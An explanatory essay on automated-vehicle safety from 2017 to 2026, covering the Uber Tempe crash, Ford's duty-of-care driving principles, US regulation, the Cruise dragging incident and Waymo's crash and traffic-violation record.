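At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 carrying Uber's experimental driving system approached at about 45 miles an hour, the speed limit, with one operator in the driver's seat. NTSB investigators reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian.

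| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
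| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the system reclassified the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. Uber also had not designed the system to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, because a false alarm might otherwise cause a violent and unnecessary maneuver. The system did not warn the operator during that second. Afterward, it would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely without exceeding its braking limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles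 an hour.

Police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, a car traveling at 43 miles an hour stops in about 68 feet, and Herzberg was roughly 70 feet away when the system recognized the emergency. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but probably at a much lower speed. Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking for its tests without fully replacing them.

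Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until about one second before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and named her inattention as the probable cause.

The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against operators becoming complacent, and traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture. Uber could check recordings of its operators but rarely did. It had cut the crew from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB also named Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of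 testing as contributing factors.

### A crash that looked bad

In his 2017 lecture, Gerdes warned that mechanical failures can look much worse than human ones. He described a vehicle that fails to detect something and "continues to plow ahead", and predicted that people would replay the images and become afraid. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the Tempe crash, so any comparison between it and his earlier statements is not his own.

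The Tempe crash looked very similar, but its cause was different. The car detected Herzberg early enough to stop. It failed because of how Uber had designed it to respond to an object it could not identify. In Stanford CIS's *Report on Uber crash questions testing of self-driving cars*, Smith argues that a system that doesn't know what is in front of it should slow down. Gerdes had discussed this choice at the crosswalk. Uber had worried more about braking unnecessarily, and Herzberg died as a result.

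The prediction about fear was fairly accurate. In a 2018 survey by the motoring association AAA, 73% of American drivers said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, up from 63% in late 2017, according to Automotive Fleet. The Tempe crash probably contributed, though its effect can't be separated from that of other news in the survey results. By 2025 the share who were afraid had fallen back to about six in ten, according to AAA's *For Many Americans, Concept of Self-Driving Is Cause for Concern*.

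Trust after a crash also depends on what the company does next. Smith (2018), in *Uber's Fatal Crash*, wrote that the investigation would test whether Uber was becoming a trustworthy company. The car had recorded plenty of data, but this would help only if people could believe the data, so he wanted Uber not to touch its systems unless credible observers were present. In his account of trust, Gerdes emphasized riding and access and said little about how a company should act after a crash.

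### What voluntary guidance could not prevent

The crash is harder to reconcile with Gerdes's reliance on voluntary guidance for road tests. In 2017 he had said that a developer should explain how its vehicle handles anything that can happen within its operational design domain. Uber had limited its Tempe tests to routes it had already mapped and speeds of up to 45 miles an hour, and pedestrians were a foreseeable part of that domain. The city counted 66 on this stretch of road in one day in June 2018, although a nearby concert may have raised the number. A brick pattern on the median also looked like a path, but signs told pedestrians to use the crosswalk 380 feet away.

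By Gerdes's standard, Uber had not prepared for its domain, but federal guidance gave nobody the power to stop the test. A signed letter might not have exposed the problem, because a company could have named the human operator as its fallback without explaining how it kept that person alert. The NTSB wanted Arizona to require this explanation in permit applications and have experts evaluate it before granting a permit.

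Gerdes had defended guidance partly because nobody yet knew the best way to build an automated vehicle. That uncertainty applied to predicting where a pedestrian would walk, but Uber's other failures were easier to foresee. Carmakers already sold automatic emergency braking, which he had discussed in the same lecture, and Uber already had a camera pointed at its operator. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo's braking system available during tests, put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

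## 2019 to 2026: following the law as a basis for trust, and the record since

Elaine Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk when the Uber test car killed her, and Uber had not designed its software to expect pedestrians there. The rule Gerdes described to Stanford HAI in January 2023 would cover people in her position. He said an automated vehicle owes every road user a duty of care, the legal obligation to act with reasonable care. Even if someone runs a red light, the vehicle should do everything physically possible to avoid hitting that person. It may break a traffic law if that is necessary to avoid the collision, but it may not endanger anyone else.

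The rule came out of a project with Ford, which has a corporate policy of always following the law. The team asked whether the policy applied to driving software, and when breaking a traffic law might be ethical. Gerdes was one of six authors of the resulting paper, in which D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed that a vehicle should:

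- keep a strict duty of care to each road user, and never breach it toward one person to resolve a conflict with another;
- set aside a traffic rule only when a collision is imminent, no lawful action would avoid it, obeying would do more harm, and nobody else's safety suffers;
- otherwise obey every explicit traffic rule;
- where a rule calls for judgment, keep traffic moving if this creates no unreasonable risk.

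The exception for collisions rests on the necessity defense, in which a driver admits breaking a rule but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. Under Florida's jury instructions, the danger must be real and imminent, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm caused. Some courts have gone further, including Texas's highest criminal court, which held in *Leming v. Texas* that leaving a lane to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist is not an offense when it is prudent. Drivers have no comparable defense if they speed because other drivers are speeding.

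D'Amato and colleagues also had a policy reason for strict obedience to traffic law. Human drivers may ignore a new speed limit, but a fleet programmed to obey the law would slow down as soon as the limit changed. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that this was how to keep automated vehicles accountable to people.

### Turning reasonable care into distances

Most American traffic codes require drivers to stay in their lane, keep a "reasonable and prudent" following distance and drive at a reasonable speed, and engineers have to turn these words into numbers for an automated vehicle.

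Suppose a vehicle that reacts in half a second and can brake at 0.7 g is following a car at 45 miles an hour, or 66 feet a second. If both brake equally hard, the gap has to cover only the distance traveled during the reaction time, which is 33 feet. If the car in front could stop dead, the follower would also need its whole braking distance, *v*²/2*a*, or about 97 feet, for a total of 130. The right gap depends on what a driver can reasonably expect of the car in front. Florida courts presume that the rear driver in a collision was negligent, but an unexpected stop by the front car can overturn that presumption, which suggests that the law does not require the longest gap.

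In the Ford design, the motion planner is the software that chooses the vehicle's path over roughly the next 10 seconds. It keeps three boundaries around the vehicle. The outermost protects passengers from uncomfortable braking. The middle one, the duty-of-care envelope, is the smallest distance that still counts as reasonable care, and it varies with speed, road surface and the type of road user. The innermost, the collision envelope, is the edge of the vehicle plus an allowance for sensor error. The planner treats a collision as imminent only when it predicts that something will cross the collision envelope.

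It then looks for a path that avoids the collision, obeys the traffic code and keeps its distance from everyone. If it finds none, it may come closer than the envelope allows to whoever or whatever created the danger. If that isn't enough, it may break the traffic code, but only if it brings nobody else into the envelope and can return to lawful driving or stop safely afterward. If all of these fail, it brakes and steers as hard as it can to soften the impact.

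At every step the planner must keep its distance from uninvolved people. Taken literally, this rule forbids swerving slightly too close to an oncoming car, even if the cars would almost certainly miss each other and a pedestrian would die without the swerve. D'Amato and colleagues warn that too large an envelope would remove usable escape routes, but they give no numbers for its size. Developers would have to choose the numbers, and in some emergencies who gets hurt would depend on their choice.

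### Two answers to the trolley problem

In the trolley problem, a thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In 2017, Gerdes told an audience at MIT that an engineer would first ask why the trolley had no backup brakes. The engineer would add them, then fence off the side track and put up a warning sign. If both sets of brakes failed and someone had climbed the fence, the trolley would still kill that person, but the engineer would have been reducing risk without deciding who deserved to live.

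In 2023, Gerdes used the law to decide what an automated vehicle should do if a bicycle suddenly enters its lane while a car is coming the other way. He said the vehicle should brake as hard as it can and stay out of the oncoming lane, even if it will hit the cyclist, because the people in the other car are not part of the conflict. He thought it practically impossible to calculate in an instant which collision would do less harm. He also expected a manufacturer to face significant liability if its vehicle took one life to save five.

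The two answers are not fully consistent. The trespasser on the side track broke a rule but did not make the brakes fail, and under the 2023 rule a vehicle owes care to rule-breakers too, so it would probably not be allowed to turn toward the trespasser.

Gerdes's point about uncertainty is persuasive when both possible collisions are severe, but less so when a vehicle could avoid a pedestrian by scraping the side of a slow-moving car. Software might predict with some confidence that the people in that car would be unhurt, but D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, whatever its severity. They concede that their principles do not guarantee the best outcome.

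### The double yellow line

In 2017, Gerdes used the double yellow line to show how safety, mobility and the law can conflict. He first described a van parked where it shouldn't have been. As he described California's code, it made no exception for such a van, so a driver was supposed to stop behind it, though he doubted anyone in the room would. His second example was a cyclist on a hilly road. Drivers routinely cross the line to give cyclists more room, though the code required them to stay on their own side and slow down. He suggested that the line might matter less for a car that could detect on its own whether the other lane was clear.

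Under the 2023 rule, a vehicle may cross the line to avoid an imminent collision with a cyclist if nothing is coming the other way. It may not cross just to give the cyclist extra room, because it can slow down and wait, which takes longer but need not put the cyclist in danger.

The parked van is a harder case because the automated vehicle may have to wait indefinitely. No collision is imminent, so the safety exception doesn't apply. D'Amato and colleagues offer a partial solution. If a state's code lets drivers cross the line to avoid an obstruction, a developer may treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and pass it when reasonably safe. If the code explicitly forbids crossing, as Gerdes said California's did, the automated vehicle must stay put or find another lawful route, and the developer should ask regulators to change the rule. This is more open than letting programmers choose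 which laws to follow, but it doesn't help drivers stuck behind the vehicle in the meantime.

In 2017 Gerdes wanted flexibility in either the vehicles or the law, so that automated vehicles could drive as people do. He worried that vehicles keeping to the speed limit would become roadblocks on the highway. By 2023 he had given up on flexibility in the vehicles. He rejected "naturalistic driving", in which a vehicle speeds because the humans around it are speeding, and said it had no legal basis. The paper acknowledges that strict compliance may reduce mobility, but it doesn't estimate by how much.

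### Whether a known rule would reassure people

Gerdes thought people might have read that automated vehicles would rank their worth to society. He had some reason to think so, because members of the public had chosen who should die in imaginary crashes in the Moral Machine, an MIT project. According to D'Amato and colleagues, Americans tended to choose the elderly, the obese and people with criminal records. Gerdes expected people to be reassured that a vehicle would never make such a calculation, and that they had nothing to fear from it if they followed the rules.

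This promise does less for people who can't reliably follow the rules, especially small children. In January 2026 a Waymo vehicle struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, leading to a federal investigation, according to Futurism. A child who runs into the road may be breaking the traffic code, but a prudent speed near a school has to allow for that possibility.

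In the July 2023 talk *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes (2023) argued that society had already answered the question of how safe is safe enough through what it expects of human drivers. Duty of care provides a standard for judging a particular maneuver. But software designed to meet it will sometimes fail to detect a pedestrian, and the standard doesn't specify how often that is acceptable.

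The law professor William Widen and Philip Koopman, the engineer who testified to Congress that year, also wanted to build on duty of care. In JURIST's *Federal Action Is Needed to Maintain Trust in Automated Vehicle Technology* (2023), they asked for legislation recognizing that automated vehicles owe this duty and making the manufacturer responsible for it. Gerdes hoped other companies would adopt the Ford principles as best practice, which would leave each company free to ignore them. Widen and Koopman also thought an industry earned trust through its conduct. They compared the automated vehicle industry with the early railroads, which lost public goodwill partly by opposing air brakes and investigating accidents in secret.

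### Federal rules after 2017

Gerdes had expected guidance to develop into standards and law. Instead, the Department of Transportation issued more voluntary guidance in 2017, 2018 and 2020. In December 2020 NHTSA sought comment on a possible safety framework for automated driving, but in September 2023 Widen and Koopman were still urging federal legislators to make the industry's own safety standards mandatory.

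The agency moved faster on data, ordering companies in June 2021 to report crashes involving automated vehicles and advanced driver assistance. This gave the public a national record that did not depend on companies choosing to share. But the order did not require companies to report how many miles they had driven, so outsiders could not calculate crash rates from the reports alone. In 2025 NHTSA eased the order, in part by no longer requiring reports of automated-vehicle crashes that caused only minor property damage.

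NHTSA also began changing standards that assumed a human driver. In 2022 it adapted its crash-protection rules to vehicles without manual controls. In June 2026 the department proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated vehicles, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. These changes make vehicles without conventional controls easier to certify but set no requirement for how well the software drives.

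NHTSA was still at an early stage of writing such a requirement. On the regulatory agenda of the White House budget office, OMB, the agency lists a planned rulemaking that would first seek comment on how to assess automated driving. The agency expects to eventually identify driving skills it can check with objective, repeatable tests. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was still developing requirements for on-road behavior in July 2026. Gerdes had estimated in 2017 that a new standard realistically takes about seven years, and almost ten years had passed since the first policy.

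### Cruise in 2023

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, then ran her over. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her. Pulling over is often a sensible fallback, but here it added to her injuries.

*Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, treats the failure to program for this hazard as a clear breach of the developer's duty. Waymo and the driving-technology company Mobileye had documented designs in which the vehicle stops after a collision. The Ford principles similarly held that if a vehicle's sensors fail when it is about to hit someone, it should act as if the person is still there. Applying this precaution after an impact would have given good reason to keep the car where it was.

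After California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, the company grounded its whole fleet to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). State officials accused Cruise of not fully disclosing the video of the crash, which Cruise denied, according to Axios' *How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust*. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had given NHTSA a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding its driverless-taxi business that December.

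Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Axios that companies build trust by being open about their vehicles' limitations. In 2017 Gerdes had asked companies to be open about their design choices, but his 2023 rule concerns how a vehicle drives, so it would not have stopped Cruise from misleading its regulators. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the Cruise case.

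### Waymo's crash record

In 2018 Gerdes wanted a measure of safety that didn't require waiting for people to die. By 2026 Waymo had driven far enough for researchers to compare less severe crashes. Waymo calculated that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

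These are Waymo's own calculations, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, also found a large difference. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). At those rates, Waymo had about 64 crashes and human drivers would have had about 203 over the same distance, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

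The result varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). A figure for the whole fleet therefore depends on where the cars drive and may not hold in a new city. Hughes (2026) cautioned in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data are much harder to sort through for automated vehicles than for human drivers.

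Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from older miles may not describe the current fleet. He considered human drivers a reasonable starting point but wanted expanding services to be "magnitudes safer". American drivers are also a low benchmark. Smith (2026), in *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, told a Senate committee that driving in the United States was twice as deadly as in Canada or Australia. An 82% reduction would meet that higher standard too if it also applied to deaths. But human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 270 million miles, so there is still little evidence on deaths alone.

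### Lawful driving in practice

Crash rates don't include traffic violations that cause no crash. In November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo vehicles had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times since the school year began. Some violations came after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them, and the company issued a recall in December. The law explicitly requires vehicles to stop for school buses, and passing one does nothing to avoid a collision, so each violation was a failure under the Ford principles even though no child was hurt.

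Waymo had similar trouble on California freeways, where it began carrying passengers in November 2025. The state restricted the service in May 2026 because of incidents in construction zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide before gradually resuming them in late July. On November 5, 2026, three of its vehicles entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco.

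California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and the cars' recurring incursions into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets but continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Gerdes does not appear to have commented publicly on the decision.

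Automated vehicles still had trouble with work zones and traffic police ten years after the 2016 policy asked developers to prepare for them. In July 2026 the department urged developers to stop their vehicles from interfering with police, fire trucks and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. In a commentary published by Stanford CIS after Waymo vehicles caused traffic jams during a power outage, the author argued that first responders in San Francisco and Austin were effectively subsidizing the industry.

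A developer can program a vehicle to obey the law, but the vehicle also has to recognize lane closures and what patrol cars are doing. Waymo may keep its driverless cars off California's freeways for some time, because it must first show the state that they can handle these situations safely. California could impose that condition because driverless companies need its permits. NHTSA can order a recall, but it still has no standard for testing how the vehicles drive.
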